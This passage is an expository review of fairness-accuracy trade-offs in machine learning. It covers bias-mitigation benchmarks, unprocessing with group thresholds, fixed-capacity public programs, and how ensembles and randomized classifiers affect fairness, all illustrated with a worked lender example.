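Sorelle Friedler and colleagues warned in a 2019 benchmark, *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, that results shifted with the random split between training and test data and with how researchers prepared the files. Later comparisons deal with the first problem by running far more repeats, but the second remains. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) describes large performance differences between datasets and strong sensitivity to data processing in comparisons of fairness algorithms. To address this, it offers a corpus of 44 tabular datasets, with 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. By that standard, the 938 combinations above are a narrow sample because they all come from five files. Repeating them many times gives precise results for those files, but how well the results apply to a new lender or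 hospital is much less certain.

Results in healthcare depend just as much on the task. Dehghani, Paiva and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy-fairness trade-off in ML for healthcare*, found a different best method for each of three clinical predictions. Adversarial debiasing improved fairness by 95% in breast cancer diagnosis with no loss of accuracy, reweighing improved it by 41% in stroke prediction, and the reject option improved it by nearly 50% in detecting Alzheimer's disease. In many other cases, improving fairness reduced accuracy, and combining methods from several stages of the pipeline didn't reliably help. Relative improvements like these can exaggerate a method's benefit, since narrowing a gap from 2 points to 0.1 is also a 95% improvement.

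Two Italian-led benchmarks from 2025 measure more than lost accuracy. In *Examining the Impact of Bias Mitigation Algorithms on the Sustainability*, De Martino, Voria and colleagues ran 3,360 experiments with six methods, four datasets and four types of model. Mitigation generally reduced accuracy and increased training time and storage. The reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues improved fairness most but used significantly more energy, as expected of a method that trains a new model in every round. Its grid-search version also used significantly more energy, and sometimes made fairness worse when it had to handle several protected attributes.

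The other benchmark, *Fairness on a Budget, Across the Board* by Parziale, Voria and colleagues, used 5,940 training runs to test whether ordinary engineering steps could reduce bias. These steps included oversampling, filling in missing values, feature selection and rescaling features to a common range. Adding random noise to the data improved fairness in classification, particularly on the recidivism, finance and crime datasets. Feature selection and rescaling generally gave a reasonable balance between fairness and performance, but the best choice varied with the dataset and the task. These techniques have no fairness target, so a lender that needs a particular fairness ratio couldn't rely on them to reach it.

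Large language models have so far been a poor substitute for conventional bias mitigation methods on tabular data. Li and colleagues turned each person's record into a sentence and gave GPT-4o-mini a few labeled examples, chosen in eight ways meant to reduce bias. Averaged over the six tasks, conventional methods had 11.1% higher accuracy, 9.3% higher macro-F1 and smaller fairness gaps. Four stronger models, including GPT-5, did not reverse the result on Adult. Fine-tuning on all the training data closed much of the gap with conventional methods, but it gave no significant fairness advantage and better performance in only 37.5% of comparisons.

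Earlier papers had reported more promising results for language models, and Li and colleagues traced much of the difference to those papers' test sets, which had equal numbers of people from each group and with each label. The average selection gap was 138% larger on a test set with the natural proportions of the Adult dataset. A balanced test set has no difference in base rates, so a perfect classifier would show no selection gap on it. A method can therefore appear to reach parity without losing accuracy if balancing has already removed most of the conflict between the two.

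Tabular foundation models are a stronger alternative to conventional models. These neural networks are trained in advance on many tables and predict labels for a new table from examples supplied as input, with no further training. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) reports that one such model, TabPFN, has been more accurate than carefully tuned ensembles of decision trees on tables with fewer than 10,000 training records. Better predictions could increase the accuracy lost by enforcing parity, as they did when the lender in the running example bought better data.

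Mitigation for these models usually means changing the examples they receive. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) compared several ways of doing this on US census survey data and other datasets, and found that TabPFN generally gave better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than a rival model, TabICL. One configuration reached 80.1% accuracy with a selection gap of 8.9 points. Its equal opportunity gap was 3.3 ± 3.9 points. Because the variation between runs was larger than the gap, ranking methods by equal opportunity would be unreliable at that level of noise.

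In image classification, improving fairness doesn't always reduce accuracy, and the two can even improve together. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that well-tuned ordinary training could match or beat specialized fairness methods, and that no method was best on every dataset. Methods that add a fairness penalty had the clearest trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. RandAug, which randomly alters training images and was not designed for fairness, improved both on several datasets. The benchmark used different criteria to select the ordinary models and the fairness methods, which may explain some of the difference between them.

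## How the choice of baseline changes the measured cost

A measured cost is the difference in accuracy between two models, which often differ in more than fairness. Suppose the lender's current model has an accuracy of 0.78 and a selection gap of 30 points, and a vendor offers a model with the same accuracy and no gap. Comparing the two gives a measured cost of zero. But the vendor's model may have scores that separate applicants as well as the better data did in the earlier example. In that case, it would reach 0.84 without a fairness constraint, so parity lowers its accuracy by six points. The comparison misses this loss because the vendor's better scores offset it.

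How strictly a method closes the gap also affects the measured loss of accuracy. A method that leaves a gap of 10 points will usually lose less accuracy than one that closes the gap completely, even when both use the same scores and change the decisions that reduce accuracy least. With the vendor's scores, the first would lose two points of accuracy and the second six.

Tuning effort also matters because mitigation methods are sensitive to random seeds, feature selection and hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate). Ganesh and Cheng (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, found that most methods perform comparably when each is tuned separately. If a benchmark runs every method in the same setup, the choice of setup can therefore determine which method performs best. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*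 tuned each method separately on each dataset, using more than 10,000 GPU hours. It found that the choice of optimizer, the algorithm that updates a model's weights, consistently shifted the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Many earlier studies had held such settings fixed.

### Reading a cost from a frontier

A better comparison uses the whole accuracy-fairness frontier. The cost at a given fairness gap is the accuracy at the same frontier's unconstrained end minus the best accuracy attainable at that gap. The table gives the lender's frontier for statistical parity with its own scores and with the vendor's.

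| Selection gap | Best accuracy, lender's scores | Best accuracy, vendor's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 20 points | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 10 points | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The frontier also shows how much of the accuracy loss comes from the constraint and how much from the method. Reweighing with group as an input lowered the lender's accuracy by four points and left a gap of 10 points in B's favor. The best accuracy at a gap of that size is 0.76, so the constraint accounts for two of the four points and the other two come from overshooting. A useful method should beat the line given by Fairea's random overwriting, but no method using the same scores can beat the frontier.

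Researchers estimate the frontier of a real population by plotting the models they have trained and drawing a line through those that no other model dominates, meaning that no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The line therefore depends on which models they trained. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, trained a large grid of models to predict which classroom funding requests on a donation website would fail. Choosing the fairest model from the grid removed the disparity between richer and poorer schools but lost nearly half of the precision. Setting separate thresholds for the two groups of schools achieved similar fairness with a negligible loss. The grid alone would have shown a steep trade-off that separate thresholds mostly avoid.

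Sampling error also makes the estimated accuracy-fairness frontier uncertain. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) trains a single model that can produce the whole frontier and puts confidence intervals around it. An auditor can use these intervals to check whether a model's distance from the frontier is larger than the uncertainty in the frontier.

Some researchers reduce each curve to one number. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) compares methods by hypervolume, which for two measures is the area between the curve and a fixed reference point. The ranking of methods stayed largely the same when the reference point moved. But hypervolume doesn't show where a curve bends. A lender that must reach full parity needs to know this, because closing the last ten points of the gap lowers accuracy by four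 points with the vendor's scores and by one point with the lender's own.

### Unprocessing a fair model

Many researchers had proposed elaborate methods as improvements on the simple one of setting group-specific thresholds after training. But they usually required the simple method to equalize the groups exactly, while their own methods only narrowed the gap, and the two sides often started from different base models. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, designed an experiment to remove both differences.

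Unprocessing reverses a fairness adjustment by keeping the fair model's scores and picking the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy, with no fairness requirement. In the lender's reweighed model, which lowered A's scores and raised B's, thresholds of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B restore the original decisions and their accuracy of 0.78. Reweighing had not damaged the ranking of applicants within either group, so the whole four-point loss came from where the cutoff fell.

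Once every model has an unconstrained version, the experimenter can tighten each one to any chosen level of fairness. Cruz and Hardt measured unfairness as the largest difference between any two groups in true positive rate or false positive rate. For each allowed difference, they found the best thresholds with a linear program, which usually took a few seconds to solve. In one example, exact equality required making some decisions at random, but allowing a difference of 0.05 did not.

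Cruz and Hardt compared 20 algorithms. Four were ordinary learners: gradient boosting (which builds many small decision trees in sequence), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The other 16 paired these learners with five fairness methods, including learned fair representations and both versions of the reductions method. The experiment covered 11 scenarios: five prediction tasks from a US census survey, each run with four racial groups and again with two, and one task from the MEPS medical survey. In each scenario, Cruz and Hardt trained every algorithm 50 times with randomly chosen hyperparameters, which gave 1,000 models per scenario and 11,000 in total.

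For each scenario they did the following:

1. Train the 1,000 models on the training data.
2. Unprocess all of them on validation data and keep the one with the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness.
3. Find the best group thresholds for that single model at each tolerance, in steps of 0.01.
4. Compare the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on test data.

In every scenario, the curve from the single most accurate model matched or beat all the others, within 95% confidence intervals. A developer could have ignored fairness until the last step without getting a worse result. The two reductions, the slowest fairness methods, took ten to a hundred times as long to train as the others.

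In the main experiment with four groups, plain gradient boosting was the most accurate model for predicting income and public health coverage, but models that used fairness methods were the most accurate on the other three tasks. For commuting time and employment, the best model was gradient boosting on data from which a fairness method had removed correlations with race. For predicting who had moved house, it came from a reductions method. A study that compared these three models with a plain baseline might have reported that fairness methods improved accuracy. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods benefit from more computation. That could explain the reductions result, but it is less likely to explain the other two, because removing correlations takes little extra time. Chance could also explain the results, since each winner was the best of 300 models based on gradient boosting.

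The equalized odds gap also depended on the number of groups. On the income task, the most accurate model had a gap of 0.38 with four racial groups and 0.16 with two. On the other four census tasks, the gap with two groups was below 0.1 before mitigation, and on two of them it was below 0.01, which leaves almost nothing to correct.

### Where the result may not hold

Hardt and colleagues proved that adjusting near-ideal scores is close to optimal, which gives a theoretical reason to expect this result. Gradient boosting on a million census records probably produces such scores, but it may not on smaller datasets. MEPS was the smallest dataset in the experiment and had the widest confidence intervals, so a competing method could have been somewhat better there without the test detecting it. Cruz and Hardt also note that other researchers have constructed cases in which post-processing is far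 from optimal, though they found no such case among their real datasets. They excluded COMPAS and German Credit because of problems with the data.

They tested only equalized odds. For statistical parity, *Fairness vs Performance* provides a smaller test on Adult. It trained a logistic regression without sex as a feature on 5,000 people, then tried 10,000 pairs of thresholds for men and women on the remaining 40,222. The resulting frontier lay clearly above that of PF-SMG, a method that searches for good trade-offs during training. Choosing the best pairs on the test data makes the thresholds look slightly better than they are, but the effect should be small with so many people.

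Being able to use a person's sex as an input doesn't fully explain the difference in accuracy. At the point of highest accuracy, the best rule has the same threshold for men and women, so knowing a person's sex doesn't help, yet PF-SMG was still less accurate because its cutoff wasn't sharp. At a selection gap of 5 points, PF-SMG had in effect learned a lower threshold for women and a higher one for men, even though sex was not among its inputs. A company that avoids explicit group thresholds for legal reasons may therefore end up with implicit ones.

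Still, a method that can't use the protected attribute at decision time should be compared with others under the same restriction, because the loss can be much larger without the attribute, as it was for the lender. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) compares its method mainly with others that don't use the attribute at that stage, and labels a version that does use it an "Oracle". Both comparisons are informative, but only the first shows whether the method is good given its restrictions.

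There is less evidence outside tabular data. Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, applied the threshold method to neural networks for face photographs and chest X-rays, and found that it made predictions fairer while preserving performance. They did not search for the best method overall, so their results support using thresholds on images but do not rule out a better method.

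Two recent studies are harder to reconcile with a single best method. *FairRF* (2026) found that the best method depended on the fairness measure. Reweighing with logistic regression was best for statistical parity, and post-processing with a random forest was best for the average odds difference, while no method clearly won on equal opportunity. The two winners used different base models, so part of the ranking may reflect the models, a confound that unprocessing removes. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that the most accurate pretrained models, TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2.5, were also among the least fair, and suggested that their accuracy came with a substantial loss of fairness. However, the result from census data suggests that an accurate model with a large gap may still give the best fair classifier once it has group thresholds, which can only be checked by comparing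 the models at the same gap.

Combining fairness methods doesn't seem to help much either. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) trained models under a fairness constraint and then post-processed them, using the census income data and ENEM, another tabular dataset. The combination generally performed better than one of the two methods alone and worse than the other. Lamba and colleagues found that adding group thresholds to other methods made those methods fairer, but the combinations were no more accurate than thresholds alone.

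### When only a fixed number of people can be helped

In all of these comparisons, the number of people selected depends on the classifier. Many public programs, however, have money for only a fixed number of places. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four such problems, three of them with government agencies. In each, a model ranks people, buildings or projects by risk, and the program acts on those at the top of the list.

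| Problem | Predicted event | Places on the list | Base rate | Groups compared | p-value for the change in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 500 | 12% | Race | 0.84 |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | Violation within a year | 500 | 43% | Neighborhood income | 0.47 |
| Student support, El Salvador | Not returning to school | 10,000 | 25% | Over-age for the grade or not | 0.71 |
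| School crowdfunding, US | Project not fully funded | 1,000 | 24% | School poverty | 0.83 |

Rodolfa and colleagues measured fairness by recall, the share of people in need in each group whom the program reaches. Equal recall across groups is called equal opportunity. They measured performance by precision among those on the list. They chose the model and the number of places for each group using data from one period, then applied them to a later period, as a real program would have to. They repeated this over five to ten periods for each problem.

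Without mitigation, recall in the mental health problem was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity reached 250% in the student problem. Group-specific thresholds substantially narrowed the disparities, and precision changed by less than one percentage point in all four problems. In one period of the mental health problem, the average change in precision across all trained models was −0.0006, with a standard deviation of 0.0087. The p-values above are weak evidence by themselves, since a test on five or ten periods can easily miss a real difference. The small size of the changes is more convincing, although a one-point drop in precision on the student list would still mean 100 places going to students who would have returned anyway.

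The limited number of places probably explains much of this. If the lender can make only 20 loans and picks recipients at random from the 50 applicants who score 0.9, about 16 will be from A and four from B. It would then reach 25% of A's repayers and 11% of B's. Giving 12.6 loans to A and 7.4 to B, on average, makes both figures 20%. Precision stays at 0.90 because all these applicants have the same score. If the lender makes 90 loans instead, equalizing recall means moving about 9.5 of them from A's 0.6 scorers to B's 0.4 scorers, and precision falls by about two points.

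Rodolfa and colleagues similarly suggest that small changes are enough because, near the top of a list, people in need are common just above and just below the cutoff. They expect larger losses of accuracy where programs have more places or where the model predicts much worse for one group. In the mental health problem, they varied the number of places and found almost no change in precision at any size they tried. However, all four problems are assistance programs, and the study used only one fairness measure.

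The short list also makes some fairness methods less effective. Lamba and colleagues tested one that equalizes false negative rates during training. It reduced disparities only slightly in three of the four problems and increased them in the fourth. They attribute this to the method enforcing fairness at its own decision boundary, which the program then moves to fill its list.

Precision on a fixed list is not comparable with F1 over everyone. If a program selects k people and P people are truly positive, then

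F1 = precision × 2k / (k + P).

A cohort in El Salvador has about 300,000 students, of whom roughly 75,000 would not return to school. With 10,000 places, F1 is about 0.24 times precision, so a one-point fall in precision lowers F1 by only about a quarter of a point. F1 is low however good the list is, because most of the students at risk are not on it. A classifier tuned for F1 would select far more students and would have to adjust for fairness among people whose risk is less certain. The negligible accuracy losses in these four programs are therefore good evidence for short lists, but little evidence about F1 losses on datasets such as Adult, where the model decides how many people to select.

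## How combining models affects performance, stability and fairness

Many of the models in the experiments above were already ensembles. Gradient boosting, the basis of the most accurate models in Cruz and Hardt's study, adds up the outputs of many decision trees (the ensemble's members), and a random forest averages them. How much an ensemble can improve average performance or make results less variable depends on how the developer trains the members and combines their outputs.

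### Four kinds of ensemble

*An Empirical Study of Modular Bias Mitigators and Ensembles* (Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues, 2022) compared bagging, boosting, voting and stacking, the four standard kinds of ensemble.

Bagging trains many models of the same type on different random samples of the training data, then averages their scores or takes a vote. The developer draws each sample with replacement until it is as large as the original dataset, so some records appear several times and more than a third don't appear at all. A random forest applies bagging to decision trees and also limits each split in a tree to a random subset of the features.

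Boosting trains its members one after another. In AdaBoost, every record starts with the same weight. After each round, the algorithm raises the weights of the records that the latest member got wrong and trains the next member on the reweighted data. More accurate members count for more in the final vote. Gradient boosting instead fits each new tree to the errors left by the sum of the earlier trees, and the final score is the sum of all the trees.

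Voting trains different types of model on the same data, such as a logistic regression, a random forest and a nearest-neighbor classifier, and combines their predictions by a fixed rule. Stacking instead learns the rule by training a final model whose inputs are the members' predictions on records they did not train on.

### Averaging, voting and picking at random

Suppose three models give a loan applicant scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and the approval threshold is 0.5. The average is 0.57, so a lender that averages scores (soft voting) approves the loan. Only one of the three models would approve it, so a lender that takes a majority vote (hard voting) rejects it. A lender that picks one model at random approves it with probability one third.

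Averaging gives more influence to confident models, which helps only if their confidence is justified. *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning* (Gohar, Biswas and Rajan, 2022) describes a four-model ensemble for the Adult dataset in which a decision tree gave only scores of 0 or 1. The other three models gave scores in between, so the tree dominated the average. Averaging and majority voting gave different predictions for 558 of 9,049 people. Averaging had a higher F1 than majority voting (0.56 against 0.44) but a larger selection gap between men and women (14 points against 7).

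Gohar and colleagues attribute the difference to the tree, which was less fair than the other members. However, the tree's own F1 also differed between the two versions. The combination rule can't explain that, so some of the difference may come from retraining. In another of their ensembles, averaging was the fairer rule.

### How much variance averaging removes

Suppose that retraining a model makes an applicant's score vary with variance s², and that any two members' scores have correlation r. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. For n members, that means n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n²:

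variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

With r = 0.3 and n = 10, the bracket is 0.3 + 0.07, so 37% of the variance remains and the standard deviation falls to 61% of its original value. The table gives the remaining share of the variance in other cases.

| Members | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 91% |
| 100 | 1% | 31% | 90% |

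Adding members shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below rs². O'Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, proved an exact version of this result for random forests and traced the limit to two causes: the trees reuse the same training records, and they tend to find similar rules even when trained on separate records.

Developers therefore try to make members less alike, but this can make each member worse. In simulations from *When do Random Forests work?* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025), restricting the features available at each split, as random forests do, almost always lowered variance and raised bias, the systematic error that remains after averaging over retrainings. Random forests tended to beat plain bagging on noisy data but to lose to it when many features were irrelevant.

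Averaging also can't correct an error that all the members share. If the lender's records wrongly list many of B's repayers as defaulters, ten models trained on those records will all tend to score B too low, and so will their average.

The formula covers only the variation that comes from training. In the running example, chance in the 200 test labels alone gives accuracy a standard deviation of 2.7 points. If retraining added an independent 2 points, the total would be 3.4 points. An ensemble that cut the training variance to 37% of its original value would lower the total only to 3.0. This may be why Gohar and colleagues found that fairness measures stayed unstable on small datasets even with ensembles, while the measures' standard deviations were below 0.02 on the Adult and Bank datasets.

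### Why F1 and fairness gaps have no such guarantee

The squared error of an ensemble's average score is never larger than the average squared error of its members. If three models score an applicant 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and the applicant would repay, the squared error of the average is 0.19, while the members' errors average 0.24. But F1 and fairness gaps depend on decisions, and this guarantee doesn't hold once scores are turned into decisions.

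Majority voting helps when most models are right about each person, and hurts when each repayer has only one model in their favor. Suppose three of ten applicants would repay, and each of three models approves only one applicant, a different repayer each time. Each model has an F1 of 0.5, but the majority vote approves nobody, so its F1 is zero. The lender could recover by approving anyone with at least one vote, another example of F1 depending on the threshold. If each model instead approves only two of the repayers and misses a different one, each has an F1 of 0.8, and the majority vote approves all three repayers for an F1 of 1.

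A fairness gap can widen for a similar reason. Suppose that, over repeated retraining, each borderline applicant's score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the average is 0.55 in A and 0.45 in B. A single model approves 69% of the borderline applicants in A and 31% of those in B. An ensemble with r = 0.3 and n = 10 reduces the standard deviation to 0.061, so it approves 79% and 21%. Decisions are more stable, but the gap grows from 38 to 59 points. If the average scores were 0.7 and 0.6 instead, the same ensemble would narrow the gap from 14 points to 5.

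### Random mixtures

Picking a member at random gives more predictable results. If the lender picks member j with probability pⱼ, then

accuracy = sum of pⱼ × (accuracy of member j),

and each group's selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate is the same kind of weighted average. A mixture of members that all satisfy statistical parity, or all satisfy equalized odds, therefore satisfies it too. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, showed this and noted that precision is an exception, because its denominator is the number of people each member selects.

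For example, suppose one member has a precision of 0.9 in both groups and selects 40 people from A and 10 from B. Another has a precision of 0.5 in both groups and selects 10 from A and 40 from B. An even mixture has a precision of 0.82 for A and 0.58 for B.

Mixing classifiers can also cancel out unfairness. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues constructed a case with one feature, where a higher value points to the positive label for men and the negative label for women. One layout that fits their numbers has 200 people in four blocks of 50. From the lowest value to the highest, the blocks are women with the positive label, women without it, men without it and men with it. A linear classifier on one feature has a single cutoff and selects everyone on one side of it.

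| Rule | Women selected | Men selected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select everyone | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Select no one | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Select the lowest block | 50% | 0% | 75% |
| Select the highest block | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Pick one of the last two rules at random | 25% | 25% | 75% |

A single cutoff can give men and women equal selection rates only by selecting everyone or no one, so no fair linear classifier is more than 50% accurate. The two unfair classifiers are each 75% accurate and have opposite gaps in selection rates. An even mixture of them has the average of their accuracies and the average of their gaps, so it is 75% accurate and has no gap.

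Much of this gain comes from restricting the lender to one cutoff. A rule that selects anyone in the lowest or highest block is perfectly accurate here and satisfies parity. But randomizing can help even without that restriction. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example where a deterministic classifier can satisfy parity only by giving everyone the same label, which is wrong half the time. A randomized classifier that satisfies parity is wrong three eighths of the time. Randomizing can help in this way only if many people share the same features, as at the lender's score levels, because a deterministic rule must treat them alike. Both examples are artificial. As Feffer and colleagues point out, the 2017 paper has no experiments on real datasets.

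The reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues trains its members in sequence, like boosting, and produces a randomized classifier that relies on the same averages. In the running example, the classifier picks at random between two rules, and the choice changes the decision for 40 of the 200 applicants. The 20 in group A who score 0.6 have a 25% chance of a loan, and the 20 in group B who score 0.4 have a 75% chance.

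### The objection to deciding by a draw

The main objection to randomization is that a person's outcome depends partly on luck. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta) gives the example of a spammer who beats a randomized filter by sending hundreds of copies of a message. A rejected borrower could likewise keep reapplying. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) also criticizes simple randomization for withholding information that the decision-maker already has, and for affecting people who aren't necessarily the most uncertain cases. The second criticism applies less to the lender's mixture, which affects only people near the threshold.

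Grgić-Hlača and colleagues reply that courts already assign cases to judges at random, and that a fixed cutoff gives opposite outcomes to nearly identical people. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that a randomized threshold can give similar people similar chances in cases where no deterministic classifier can. These replies are more convincing for a scarce benefit such as a scholarship than for a loan, because a rejected loan applicant may want to know what to change.

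Removing the random draw can bring back the unfairness. A majority vote weighted by the mixture's probabilities would always follow the lender's more likely rule, leaving a gap of 10 points in B's favor. Cotter and colleagues measured the effect on six datasets. Replacing the draw with this kind of vote shifted their fairness measure by up to 11 points on Law School test data but made no visible difference on COMPAS.

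They proposed hashing, which replaces the random draw with a fixed, random-looking number calculated from each applicant's features. On the Law School data, this shifted the fairness measure by only 3 points. The same applicant always gets the same answer, but two nearly identical applicants may get different ones. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) proved in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that in the worst case hashing is almost as bad at treating similar people alike as any method can be.

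Wu and colleagues also analyzed a simpler method that draws one number for everyone and approves each applicant whose chance of approval is at least that high. It treats similar people alike, but the group approval rates depend on a single draw. The lender would select 60 from A and 50 from B, or 40 and 50, or 40 and 30. The gap would always be 10 points in one direction or the other, and would average zero only over many draws. The method Wu and colleagues propose is a compromise that usually gives similar applicants the same number.

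### How fair members can make an unfair vote

Suppose three members each select 30% of both groups, so each satisfies statistical parity. In group A, they all select the same people, while in group B, their selections are independent. The majority vote selects 30% of A. It selects someone from B if all three members do, with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, or if exactly two do, with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189. It therefore selects 21.6% of B, for a disparate impact ratio of 0.72, which fails the four-fifths test.

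| Rule for combining the three members | Group A | Group B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one at random | 30% | 30% | 1.00 |
| Majority vote | 30% | 21.6% | 0.72 |
| All three must agree | 30% | 2.7% | 0.09 |
| At least one selects | 30% | 65.7% | 2.19 |

Adding members makes the majority vote less fair. It selects 16% of B with five members and 8% with 11. Which group the vote favors depends on the members' selection rate. If every member selected 70% of each group, the vote would select 78% of B and 70% of A, and at 50% it would select both groups at the same rate. The same calculation applies to equal opportunity, with true positive rates in place of selection rates.

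Full agreement in one group and independence in the other is an extreme case, but agreement between models can also differ by group in real data. *Self-consistency*, a statistic from *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), measures this agreement. Bias mitigation can itself make models disagree more. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained random forests that differed only in their random seeds to predict student performance. The forests mostly agreed until the researchers applied a fairness intervention to each one. Afterward, about 20% of the students had predictions close to a coin flip. Averaging the models' scores makes predictions more consistent, but an average of fair models is not necessarily fair.

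Gohar and colleagues found a related effect in an ensemble that averaged the scores of nine models for the German Credit dataset. Removing two members that were fair on their own narrowed the ensemble's selection gap between men and women from 20.3 to 14.8 points.

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) studied systems built from fair parts. In one of its examples, everyone in one group has a 75% chance of acceptance each time they apply. In the other group, half the people have a 50% chance and half are certain to be accepted, so the average is also 75%. After two independent applications, 93.75% of the first group and 87.5% of the second have at least one acceptance. The gap has the same cause as in the vote, where each member gives everyone in B a 30% chance but all members select the same people in A. Combining decisions affects a group differently depending on whether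 everyone in it has the same chance or some people have higher chances than others.

Dwork and Ilvento regard this failure as partly a technicality, since the second application brings everyone's chances closer together. That reasoning doesn't apply to the majority vote, which lowers the chances of everyone in B and leaves them further behind the people selected from A. Dwork and Ilvento also warn that testing the parts separately can't establish whether the whole system is fair.

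The lender should therefore measure the gap on the ensemble's final decisions and correct it there. In the three-member example, it could select everyone in B with at least two votes and a random 19% of those with one vote, which brings B's rate back to 30%. Averaged scores usually take many more values than a count of three votes, so a separate score threshold for each group would often achieve nearly the same result without random selection.

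## Experiments that combine ensembles with bias mitigation

Mitigation often lowers F1 and makes it vary more between data splits, while ensembles without mitigation can raise F1 and make it more stable. In the broadest test of the combination, Feffer and colleagues paired eight mitigation methods from AIF360 with bagging, boosting, voting and stacking on 13 datasets. The datasets range from 118 people who took a fire department's promotion exam to the 48,842 people in Adult. The study has two versions, from February and October 2022, and the figures below come from the February version unless stated otherwise.

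They began without ensembles. For each dataset, they looked for the best method that acts before training, the best that acts during training and the best that acts after it. Every candidate went through five trials of three-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into thirds and tests on each third a model trained on the other two. A candidate had to pass three filters:

1. Its average disparate impact ratio was between 0.8 and 1.25.
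2. Its precision was above zero.
3. Its average F1 was above both the mean and the median of all candidates' scores.

Of the candidates that passed, they kept the one with the highest recall or, on COMPAS, the highest precision. They then combined the selected candidates with each kind of ensemble and repeated the cross-validation. Bagging used up to 100 decision trees and boosting up to 500. Voting and stacking used four members: a random forest, a nearest-neighbor classifier, a support vector machine and XGBoost, a gradient boosting program. For mitigation during training, they replaced these members with four fair classifiers.

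The filters favor methods that close most of the gap, even when those methods lower performance substantially. Learned fair representations won the before-training category on eight datasets, and a method that edits feature values won on the other five. Reweighing, which lowered performance least in Chen and colleagues' larger comparison, never won, so the study is better evidence about strong corrections than about mild ones. Calibrated equalized odds was the only candidate in the after-training category, because the ensembles needed probabilities from their members and the other methods did not supply usable ones.

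### Average F1 and its volatility

Feffer and colleagues rescaled every result before averaging across datasets. Within each dataset, the configuration with the lowest average F1 gets 0 and the one with the highest gets 1. If F1 ranges from 0.60 to 0.64 on one dataset and from 0 to 0.80 on another, a gain of 0.1 on the rescaled measure is 0.4 points of F1 on the first and 8 points on the second. The scores in the table can therefore be used to rank configurations, but not to work out the gain in points of F1. The volatility, in parentheses, has its own scale, and lower is better.

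| Mitigation | Single model | Bagging | Boosting | Voting | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.746 (0.182) | 0.859 (0.114) | 0.804 (0.222) | 0.816 (0.082) | 0.821 (0.237) |
| Before training | 0.579 (0.379) | 0.522 (0.146) | 0.479 (0.253) | 0.436 (0.279) | 0.579 (0.497) |
| During training | 0.573 (0.483) | 0.567 (0.167) | 0.626 (0.177) | 0.511 (0.476) | 0.675 (0.583) |
| After training | 0.652 (0.174) | 0.687 (0.108) | 0.669 (0.093) | 0.597 (0.159) | 0.768 (0.285) |

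Feffer and colleagues concluded that ensembles can improve average F1 or reduce its volatility. In the October version, they wrote that ensembles improve outcomes or stability "but not both", with a few exceptions. The table generally supports this. Nine of the 12 mitigated ensembles had lower volatility than a single mitigated model, and the other three all used stacking. Five had a higher average F1. Three improved both: boosting with mitigation during training, and bagging and boosting with mitigation after training.

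Some of these differences are too small to mean much. For example, boosting with mitigation after training raised the average from 0.652 to 0.669, and the study gives no margin of error for these scores. The evidence is strongest for boosting with mitigation during training, where the average rose from 0.573 to 0.626 and the volatility fell by almost two thirds.

Mitigation also removed most of the gain from bagging. Bagging raised the score by 0.113 without mitigation, but by only 0.035 with mitigation after training. It left the score almost unchanged with mitigation during training and lowered it by 0.057 with mitigation before training. The drop probably occurred because learned representations discard detail before any member is trained, and combining members cannot restore it.

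The gains from stacking may come more from the models it combines than from stacking itself. According to the October version, the initial search used basic decision trees where a mitigation method needed a classifier, whereas stacking includes a random forest and XGBoost, which are already ensembles. A fairer test would have compared mitigated stacking with a single mitigated XGBoost model.

The accuracy lost to mitigation also looks different when the baseline is an unmitigated ensemble of the same kind. The next table gives the unmitigated score minus each mitigated score in the same column.

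| Mitigation | Loss, single model | Loss, bagging | Loss, boosting | Loss, voting | Loss, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.167 | 0.337 | 0.325 | 0.380 | 0.242 |
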